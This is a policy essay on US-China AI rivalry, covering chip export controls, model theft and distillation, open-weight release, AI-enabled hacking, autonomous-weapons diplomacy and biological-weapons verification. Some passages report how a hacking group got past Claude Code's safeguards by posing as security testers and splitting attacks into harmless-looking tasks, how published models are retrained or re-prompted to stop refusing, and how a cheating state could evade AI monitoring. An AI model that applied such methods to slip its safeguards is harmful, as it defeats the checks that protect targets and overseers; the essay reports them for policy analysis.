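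The gap matters most when the stronger model has a useful ability that the weaker one lacks. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 made partial progress on many of them but never ran its own code on the target, the step that lets an attacker take over a machine. The strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. To an attacker who needs a working break-in, this difference would matter far more than how many months separate the models.

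AI's hacking ability is improving so quickly that even a short lag leaves a large gap in ability. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, measured this ability by how long the tasks AI can handle would take human experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports the firm's estimates that this task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months. The best open model can therefore handle tasks about half as long as the best closed one.

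But a follower doesn't always need the best model. A gang that wants to hack poorly protected hospitals can do a lot of harm with a model several months behind the frontier. An army may care more about how many copies it can run than about how capable each one is, and running more copies takes more chips.

### Chips: sales, smuggling and rented computers

Export controls are meant to limit both the training and the use of Chinese models. Nvidia has repeatedly designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. Before November 2026, a supplier already needed a licence to ship advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to any company headquartered in China, wherever it operated, as The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains.

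Washington has also loosened these rules. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the proceeds. A January 2026 rule capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. But early in 2026, Chinese officials reportedly held up orders and urged companies to buy domestic chips instead, since H200 imports take sales from Huawei.

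Smugglers supply some of the rest. They typically buy chips through a company with no obvious Chinese connection, mislabel the shipment, and send it through a third country. In October 2025 a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling after exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips using false shipping papers. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, enough for a serious training run. The total number smuggled is very uncertain. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had been smuggled to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

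Chinese companies could also rent American chips abroad without smuggling them. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said ByteDance was a leading customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also said Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. That May the Commerce Department warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could be a sign of military use (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), but it didn't prohibit ordinary rentals.

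The department went much further on 16 November 2026. Its new rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another restricted country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at roughly the combined power of 750 H100 or H200 chips. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work.

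At the rate assumed earlier, 750 H100s would need more than seven months to perform the 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch AI estimates were used to train Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model from January 2026. The limit therefore slows large training runs but leaves room for ordinary business use. A Chinese company might still rent just under the limit from several unconnected data centres, which would work well for serving customers but poorly for training one large model.

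The rule is harder to evade than a ban on direct sales. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers' owners, the supplier must presume the worst, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and the rule also covers a middleman who trains models for a Chinese client. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule can apply to chips installed years ago if their owner starts renting them to such a client. Suppliers also need licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. But the rule exempts the systems that recommend videos and products, which are a large part of ByteDance's business. Officials will also decide licence applications case by case, so much depends on how strict they are.

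The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. Beijing can retaliate by restricting its own exports. In December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, it banned sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chip makers and arms manufacturers use. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on rare earths, then suspended most of them as part of a trade truce. Chip controls can therefore harm other industries, and an American president has to weigh that harm against a few months of lead.

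It's hard to say how many months the chip controls have added to the US lead. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money, so the controls clearly hurt. Yet the measured lag has stayed at a few months. Epoch AI gives almost the same score to xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from that December. Its estimates imply that training Grok 4 took over a hundred times as much computation, though it labels the Grok figure speculative. A follower can use methods that others have already worked out, so it needs far fewer chips to catch up than the leader needed to get there. The chip shortage probably does more to limit how many people and programs can use a Chinese model than to delay its development.

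### What thieves have taken

Theft could save a follower the whole cost of training. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers might take up one terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under three hours. If the developer capped outgoing network traffic at 100 kilobytes a second, the same copy would take almost four months, giving its security staff much longer to notice. Such limits are cheap, but they don't stop an employee with direct access to the disks from copying the model.

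RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five levels of protection according to the attackers each should stop:

- Level 1: amateurs.
- Level 2: professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- Level 3: criminal gangs and disloyal employees.
- Level 4: the usual operations of leading state agencies.
- Level 5: those agencies' highest-priority operations.

RAND thought nobody could yet reach the fifth level and companies would need help from national security agencies to do so. Strong protection also slows a laboratory down, because researchers who need permission for every use of the weights run fewer experiments. This gives a company in a close race a good reason to delay strong protection.

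The strongest proven case of Chinese-linked AI theft involved designs rather than model weights. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. In 2022 and 2023 he had taken more than a thousand files about Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. He pasted the text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. At the time he was working with Chinese start-ups, including one he had founded. Google's defences against foreign hackers would have made little difference, because Ding had permission to read the files.

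There is no proven public case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights. Security agencies might keep such a theft secret, and a company might never notice it, so the lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that the weights are safe.

Spies can also gain a lot from an American model without stealing it. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. The hackers pretended to be security testers and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. Its findings sometimes included passwords that didn't work.

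Anthropic said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Beijing denies sponsoring hackers, and outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check its claims. Unlike the case against Ding, this attribution has never been tested in court.

The new chip rule leaves AI companies largely responsible for preventing the theft of their model weights. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule removes a control on exporting weights that the Biden administration introduced in January 2025. The US government never enforced that control, and it wouldn't have stopped a thief anyway. Many specialists would rather deter theft by threatening a response.

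### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, which doesn't require a break-in, an engineer writes a large set of questions, sends them to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. If the strong model also shows its reasoning, the weaker one can learn some of the steps. Developers routinely and openly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American laboratories object when a competitor does it with theirs, and their terms of service forbid it.

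In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI has made similar complaints to Congress about DeepSeek. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. All these allegations come from competitors or from a government that wants to hold Chinese AI back, though the companies have account records that outsiders can't see.

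DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the charge when *Nature* published its paper on R1 in September 2025. It said it had not deliberately trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but the web pages it used probably included text that such models had written. That could well be true, and such text would be nearly impossible to avoid. Beijing rejects the American accusations as groundless.

Even if every accusation is correct, copying explains only part of China's progress. If each of the 16 million answers was 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, they would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model. The copied answers could improve a model that already works, especially at coding and long tasks, but a company still has to build that model and needs chips to run it.

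Distillation also can't transfer abilities the original model doesn't show. American companies block most requests to turn software flaws into attacks, so someone copying the public versions would collect few examples of how to do it. The Decoder suggests that copying may be one reason Kimi K3 was so weak at this task. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in Import AI (2026) that open models can look very strong on tests but sometimes handle unfamiliar work less well than closed ones.

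The weakness need not last. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Zhipu had its AI agents build practice environments in which GLM-5.3 could attempt a task and get a score. A model that learns from its own attempts isn't limited to what it can learn from an American model's outputs. According to Zhipu, GLM-5.3 came third among the models the company tested on the exploit test that Kimi K3 had failed (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)).

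A laboratory can make copying slower and more expensive by closing suspicious accounts, hiding its model's reasoning and checking who its customers are. The only complete defence is not to offer the model. Washington briefly imposed something close to that in June 2026, when it suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's public release. SecureWorld's *Alert* describes a broader order, under which Anthropic had to switch both models off for every user worldwide. The government cited a reported way round the models' safeguards and worries about foreign access to hacking tools. Anthropic complied within hours but publicly disputed the order. In July, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* mentioned that the government had lifted the order.

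The order shows why this defence is hard to sustain. AI companies fund their next model by selling the current one, many of their customers are foreign, and the administration wants the world to use American AI.

### Open release

Chinese companies have practical reasons to publish their weights. A company short of chips can let other people run the model on theirs. A bank in Brazil that wouldn't send its data to a server in China may be willing to use a Chinese model on its own machines. Publication also attracts engineers and wins customers from better-known American rivals, and Liang has said it earns a company respect. The Chinese government encourages publication, though, as MacCarthy observed, the government may be starting to restrict the most capable models.

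Publishing a model's weights can't be undone. AISI explains that a company selling access to a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for the copies other people hold. Users can also train a published model to stop refusing requests, often quite easily. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again a few times.

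In June 2026 a security consultant told Axios that criminals on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's limits (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that hackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Neither report shows how much more damage hackers could do with these tools than with older ones.

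For a while, open models seemed better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Semgrep, which sells code-checking software, found that GLM-5.2 slightly beat Anthropic's Claude Code at spotting one common type of flaw, for about 17 cents per flaw. Semgrep's chief technology officer told SC Media in July that no open model was close to Anthropic's Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

By late October that was harder to say. Firefox's developers publish the code for a security fix before most users receive the update, so an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 did this successfully for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Each attack required only one click from the victim. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows where to look, but criminals would still pay for it.

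Another result from that autumn suggests an even smaller gap. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes tests by the firm Vals in which models attacked two simulated company networks. A DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for an OpenAI model that only trusted partners can use. Attacks with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in fees, and those with another OpenAI model cost $17 to $46. Two simulated networks are a small sample, and the AISI and CAISI tests found a much larger gap. The price difference is probably the more reliable finding, since AISI also found open models far cheaper.

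Defenders use these models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system which stops one attack can then stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't. Delangue is probably right about large technology companies, which can update their software overnight, but most of the organisations that gangs attack can't adapt as fast as the gangs do.

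The best countermeasure so far is a head start. AISI describes the lag as a short period in which defenders can use the strongest closed models before attackers get something similar. Anthropic used its head start to give Mythos to selected partners, who had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May 2026, according to SecureWorld. A delay of four to seven months is long enough to repair a lot of software, although it doesn't help equipment that nobody updates. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, therefore seems to go too far in arguing that, because of open models, the debate about who should have access to Mythos no longer matters.

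Governments could lengthen the delay by asking developers to test a model before publishing it. Zhipu held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation, then released them. Two weeks is long enough to learn what a model can do, but too short for hospitals to prepare for it. American rules do little to lengthen the delay, because the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models reportedly leave out open ones.

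Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within about a year. Such models could also spread biological knowledge, though how much this would help an attacker is a separate question.

### A short lead and a leaky agreement

Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years, but the measured lead in released models is between four and eight months. Tighter chip controls might increase the American lead, particularly in the number of AI systems each country can run, but only until China's chip industry can replace American suppliers. A lead of a few months also justifies taking much less risk than lasting dominance would.

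American companies could keep a longer lead by using their best models only internally. They would lose revenue, but competitors couldn't copy the models by training on their answers. Beijing would then find it harder to judge how far behind it was, and RAND's exercises suggest that such uncertainty makes people more aggressive. Laboratory security matters in any case, because a short lead disappears if someone copies the weights.

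The leaks also weaken the threat of sabotage, because destroying a data centre wouldn't stop anyone elsewhere who already had a copy of the model.

A short lead makes a binding agreement easier in one way, because neither side would be giving up a large advantage.

Once the two governments had agreed on limits, the same leaks would undermine the agreement. Both could keep every promise while a company in a third country improved a published Chinese model. MIRI's draft treaty would limit such retraining, but the largest cluster it leaves uninspected could reach that limit in about ten weeks and then keep training past it.

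A workable agreement would therefore have to restrict the publication of strong models as well as their training. The two countries could do much of this without others, because nearly all the strongest developers are in one or the other. Beijing would give up one of its best ways of winning foreign users, and would probably want something in return, such as access to chips. Neither country could recall models that companies had already published, so the restriction would be less useful after each strong release.

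## Would both accept limits on autonomous weapons?

Limiting autonomous weapons would avoid some of the problems of capping frontier AI, because it would restrict how armies use the technology rather than the models themselves. Governments have discussed such limits in Geneva since 2014. The United States and China both say that people must stay in control of weapons, so agreement looks easier here than on limiting training runs. But the United States doesn't want a treaty, and China has defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that a treaty on its terms might change very little.

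### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross paper *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A soldier switches the weapon on, and sensors and software then determine what it attacks. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons uses nearly the same definition. By that definition, autonomous weapons have existed for decades. American warships have carried guns that can shoot down incoming missiles by themselves since about 1980.

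Many drones in the Ukraine war are close to being autonomous weapons. According to Mother Jones, their software takes over for the last 500 metres of an attack. The software only steers if a pilot has already picked the target, but a drone that can pick another target after the radio link fails is an autonomous weapon.

Campaigners and many governments want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the Red Cross would ban weapons that are unpredictable and those designed or used to target people directly. It would allow others under conditions, such as attacking only military objectives.

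The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. In September 2026 its 128 parties agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). A group of government experts produced the definition after three years' work. The group also agreed on elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", in the words of a United Nations transcript, so the elements could become a treaty or recommendations.

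The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member countries can block an agreement. A government that dislikes a proposal can keep objecting until the others weaken the text or give up. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" the rule. The rule's advantage is that any text that passes has the consent of the main military powers. But the CCW last restricted a type of weapon in the mid-1990s.

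### Washington wants rules without a treaty

The Pentagon's directive allows autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on, without anyone approving individual attacks. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases.

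This version was still in force in June 2026, when Trump ordered an update to account for newer AI, according to WTOP News' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Tan argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) that the directive's definitions need only an update, but warns that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

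American doctrine already anticipates less human involvement. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting principles that say future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine concerns future warfare.

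The Pentagon is also reorganising around these weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest peacetime rank (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By early December the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Earlier in the year, Anthropic had asked for a contractual assurance that the military wouldn't use its AI in fully autonomous weapons, but Hegseth insisted that the military be free to use it for any purpose the Pentagon considered lawful. Since the Pentagon rejected this limit from a supplier, it is unlikely to accept it from a foreign government.

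The United States accepts that some autonomous weapons would be illegal. In 2023 it and several allies proposed draft articles based on the existing laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. The articles would prohibit any weapon that could never be used within those laws. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* describes the underlying dispute as whether these laws are sufficient or governments urgently need new ones. The United States holds that governments mostly need to explain how the existing laws apply.

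### Beijing would ban very little

In October 2025 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said it supported negotiating a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature", which Beijing can judge for itself. It called the CCW the most appropriate forum.

It has been more specific about what it would ban. A working paper that China gave the CCW's expert group in 2022 divides autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. It gives the unacceptable kind five characteristics:

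- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous if people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war.

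Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it would endanger its owner's troops as much as the enemy. Its indiscriminate attacks would already be illegal. Adding a reliable off switch would take almost any real weapon out of the unacceptable category. The table applies the American, Red Cross and Chinese tests to five hypothetical weapons.

| Weapon | Autonomous by the Pentagon's definition? | Under the Red Cross proposal | Under China's 2022 paper |
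|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers itself to a tank its pilot has chosen | No | Outside the treaty | Acceptable |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | Yes | Allowed with limits | Acceptable |
| Drone that hunts tanks in a set area and can be recalled | Yes | Allowed with limits, if predictable | Acceptable |
| Drone that hunts people and can be recalled | Yes | Banned | Acceptable, if it can comply with the laws of war |
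| Drone that nobody can stop, kills indiscriminately and keeps learning | Yes | Banned | Unacceptable |

Chinese officials usually state the principle more broadly. China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a defence ministry spokesman, Jiang Bin, said all relevant weapons must be under human control. He was answering a question about the Pentagon's demands on American AI companies. His statement is consistent with the 2022 paper if an off switch counts as control. At an earlier CCW conference, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, urged great powers to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. But China is also building uncrewed weapons. It displayed drones, robotic submarines and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, though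 spectators couldn't tell how much human control the machines need.

### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026, 163 countries voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States voted against it, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. China was one of nine countries that abstained. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde calls China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity", according to The Straits Times. Such resolutions aren't binding, so a Chinese vote in favour would only have signalled support.

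China had also abstained in 2023 on the committee's first resolution on autonomous weapons, according to United Nations records. The United States supported that resolution, which mostly asked governments for their views, so its change of vote partly reflects the more demanding text of the later one. But American policy had clearly hardened too. In 2025 Washington also voted against a resolution on military AI much like one it had supported in 2024. It said the new one risked leading towards a system of global governance, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

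The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda that morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, was still looking for a compromise that evening. Campaigners suspected that Moscow wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

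Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate binding rules within a year. The United States proposed a five-year process that would produce a non-binding instrument. On 21 November, the parties agreed to spend two years "elaborating" an instrument by consensus. Some governments had rejected the word "negotiate", Thöni told AFP. The expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews.

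The United States therefore gave way on the timetable but not on legal force. Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia had stalled deliberately while American delegates looked for a compromise, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). But the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* reports that Russia, the United States and Israel all found the demands for a treaty premature and excessive. Both accounts are plausible, since American delegates could work hard for an agreement and still want a weak one.

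The *Guardian* also listed China among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. Protocols to the CCW bind the states that accept them, so supporting one would go further than abstaining in October. But the list is thin evidence that China would accept a protocol. It includes European and NATO countries, yet the same *Guardian* report says Britain, France and Germany resisted a binding law, so some countries on the list may be willing to discuss a protocol but not ready to sign one.

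China is more cautious in its own documents. In China (2025), a working paper submitted to the CCW a year before the conference, Beijing called for early progress in the expert group but also insisted on consensus and on balancing humanitarian concerns with legitimate military needs. It could also safely sound willing in Geneva, because it knew that Russia would object to a treaty anyway.

### What the presidents have said

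The two governments have gone somewhat further in private meetings. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The statement covers only the final decision. An AI system could still interpret radar signals, warn of an attack and recommend a response. A president with only a few minutes to accept or reject that advice would satisfy the statement, even if he had no way to check the system's output.

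American support for the principle in the Lima summit statement did not carry over to the UN. In late 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to adopt a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The resolution was broader than the Lima statement because it covered AI in command and communications systems as well as the decision to launch.

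Trump and Xi also discussed conventional forces when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions" (quoted in Rediff, 2026).

These two phrases set different standards. The first would require a person to take part in every decision, including a ship's defence against an incoming missile. The second would let AI act alone in anything short of a major action, which might include a drone attack on a single truck. Bessent, as treasury secretary, is also not responsible for the armed forces.

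The Chinese account is vaguer. Xi's call to keep AI under human control could refer to weapons, but it could equally mean preventing a civilian system from escaping its developers' control. Xinhua also reported the call as something Xi told Trump, whereas Bessent described an agreement between them.

The Lima and Shenzhen statements are not legally binding. Neither defines human control, names a weapon that either side would give up, or provides for checks on compliance. The Pentagon can keep setting up its new command and the Chinese military can keep buying drones without violating either statement. In Geneva that same week, American delegates mentioned that the presidents had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, but the delegates remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

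### Why inspecting the hardware proves little

A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't can have identical hardware. Suppose a drone's software classifies a shape on camera as a tank, sends a picture to an operator, and attacks only if the operator says yes. An engineer could delete the wait, or have the software treat five seconds of silence as a yes, without changing the hardware. Inspectors who took the drone apart would learn that it could attack by itself, as a great many drones can, but not whether it would wait for approval.

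Inspecting the software wouldn't help much. An army could show inspectors one version and load another onto the whole fleet the same day. It would also have a legitimate reason to keep a fully autonomous mode in reserve, because an enemy will try to jam the radio link. Neither power would willingly show its targeting software to the other, which could study it for ways to fool the weapon.

Even when a person approves each attack, they may have too little time to judge it. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the *Guardian*, media investigations have found that the American military is aiming for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. If 50 officers shared that work equally, each would have three minutes per decision, and if ten did, each would have 36 seconds. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule requiring human approval of every strike, but an officer with 36 seconds can do little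 more than trust the software.

Sealed records could help verify limits on autonomous weapons. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies record each attack, including what the operator saw and ordered. The army would keep the record secret but send an international body a short code calculated from it. If someone challenged an attack, the army would have to hand over the record. Investigators could then recalculate the code to check that nobody had altered the record, since any change would produce a different code.

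The method works best if the army must send each code soon after the attack, before it has time to invent a story. A missing code would then be suspicious. But investigators would first need to link the explosion to a particular army and weapon, which is difficult when both sides use similar drones. The army could also appoint an operator who approves everything, which would make the records look perfect.

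Observers could watch a test in which someone jams a drone's radio link, to see whether it still attacks. This would show only how that drone behaved with the software it carried that day. Captured weapons are better evidence, because their owner didn't choose which ones to show. Ukrainian investigators have taken apart Russian drones and found computers capable of running AI on board. But the United States and China would get this kind of evidence about each other's weapons only after they had started fighting.

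The two armed forces could take the less demanding step of comparing how they review the legality of new weapons. China is required to conduct these reviews under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified the protocol but carries out similar reviews as a matter of policy. Comparing methods might show what each side means by human control, though it wouldn't prove that either side followed its own rules in battle.

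These measures could help explain a particular attack, but none would let one power confirm that the other's whole fleet was obeying a rule. Any agreement would therefore have to depend mainly on each side having little to gain by cheating.

### Terms that both might sign

A bilateral agreement would avoid Russia's veto in the CCW. Countries that want strong rules could also negotiate their own treaty outside the CCW. Le Poidevin reports that the chair of the expert group raised this possibility in March 2026. Governments took this route in 2008 to ban cluster munitions, but neither the United States nor China joined. A separate treaty might put some political pressure on both powers, but it wouldn't bind them.

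The narrowest agreement would turn the Lima statement into a joint written commitment that only a person can decide to use nuclear weapons. Both governments already accept the principle, and neither has an obvious reason to hand the decision to a machine. Neither could verify that the other was complying, but a country that cheated would be taking a big risk with its own survival. Britain and France have made a similar commitment and could join. Extending the agreement to AI that warns of an attack would be more useful but much harder, because both militaries want faster warning.

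The next step would be rules for peacetime encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft. Each side could promise to keep its machines a certain distance from the other's forces and to let them fire only on a human order. Either navy could see whether a vessel came too close. It couldn't see whether a human had ordered a shot, but under these rules the owner would be responsible either way. This seems the most useful agreement within reach, because it would deal with the most likely source of an accidental clash around Taiwan without requiring either country to give up a weapon.

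A ban on autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war would be somewhat wider. China could sign it if the text stayed close to its 2022 definition, and the United States already accepts most of the substance. Washington would object to making it binding, partly because other countries might later try to widen the ban. It has overcome such objections before, for example when it and China accepted the CCW's ban on blinding lasers. The agreement would take few weapons out of service, but it would give both countries a shared definition to build on.

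The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require a sacrifice that neither power has offered to make. The ban may limit them less militarily than it appears to, at least in a war over Taiwan, where the most important targets would be ships, aircraft and missile launchers, although an invading or defending army would still want drones that could find soldiers on a beach. Cheating would be easy, since engineers could retrain a drone that recognises trucks to recognise people. China might accept a version that exempted any weapon with an off switch, but that exemption would defeat the ban's purpose.

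The widest rule would require a person to approve every attack. Bessent's account of what the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen, taken literally, describes this rule. A binding version would outlaw the automatic guns that protect warships and stop drones from attacking whenever an enemy jammed their radios. Either side could secretly restore the autonomous mode with a software update and gain a large advantage on the first day of a war. Neither government is likely to sign such a rule while it thinks a war over Taiwan is possible.

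## Would both accept limits on AI-enabled biological weapons?

The United States and China have both already renounced biological weapons, whereas diplomats have argued for twelve years about whether to ban any autonomous weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which took effect in 1975, forbids its members to develop, make, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It covers them "whatever their origin or method of production", so a weapon based on an AI-designed virus is already illegal.

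The treaty also requires each member to prevent anyone on its territory from making such weapons. Washington and Beijing have yet to settle what they would add to deal with AI, and how each could tell whether the other was complying.

### Why the BWC has no inspectors

The countries that negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) left out inspections. The Soviet Union opposed them, and the United States, which had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, thought biological weapons had little military value. The Soviet Union then secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme while it was a member. A country that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto an investigation.

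From 1995 to 2001, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol under which countries would have declared their most relevant laboratories and accepted some visits. George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials said the protocol would put the secrets of biodefence laboratories and drug companies at risk without catching a determined cheat. China has since called for new negotiations on a binding protocol, though its diplomats resisted some of the more intrusive measures in the original talks.

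The American objection had some basis, because vaccine and weapons factories need much the same equipment. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, recalls that officials once even considered restricting breweries. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons production. Lewis uses the mistake to show how little outsiders can learn without a country's consent.

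In December 2022, members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group must send recommendations on seven subjects, including compliance and verification, to a review conference in 2027. According to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, it had only five negotiating days left after its August session. Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science and technology, which could include AI, but were still deeply divided over transfers of biological materials and equipment. Some countries want to make these transfers easier, while others want to keep the right to refuse them. China has long complained about Western export controls in biology as well as in chips.

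In September 2025, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC and pioneer an AI verification system that everyone could trust. Three months later, Annett, DiEuliis and Giordano (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, were still discussing what such a system might do, such as searching genetic data for signs of engineering. The administration doesn't appear to have published a design since. In the second part of their analysis, also in *Artificial Intelligence*, DiEuliis, Annett and Giordano (2025) warn that a cheating state could use AI to work out what such a system would detect and then evade it.

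Even a good AI monitoring system would need people to follow up its warnings. Suppose one watches 10,000 laboratories, five of which are doing illegal work. It spots four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That gives four correct warnings and about 100 false ones, and the data doesn't show which are which. Someone would have to visit over 100 laboratories, but the BWC has a handful of staff and no right to send them. AI might make inspections cheaper by narrowing the search, but both powers would first have to agree to inspections.

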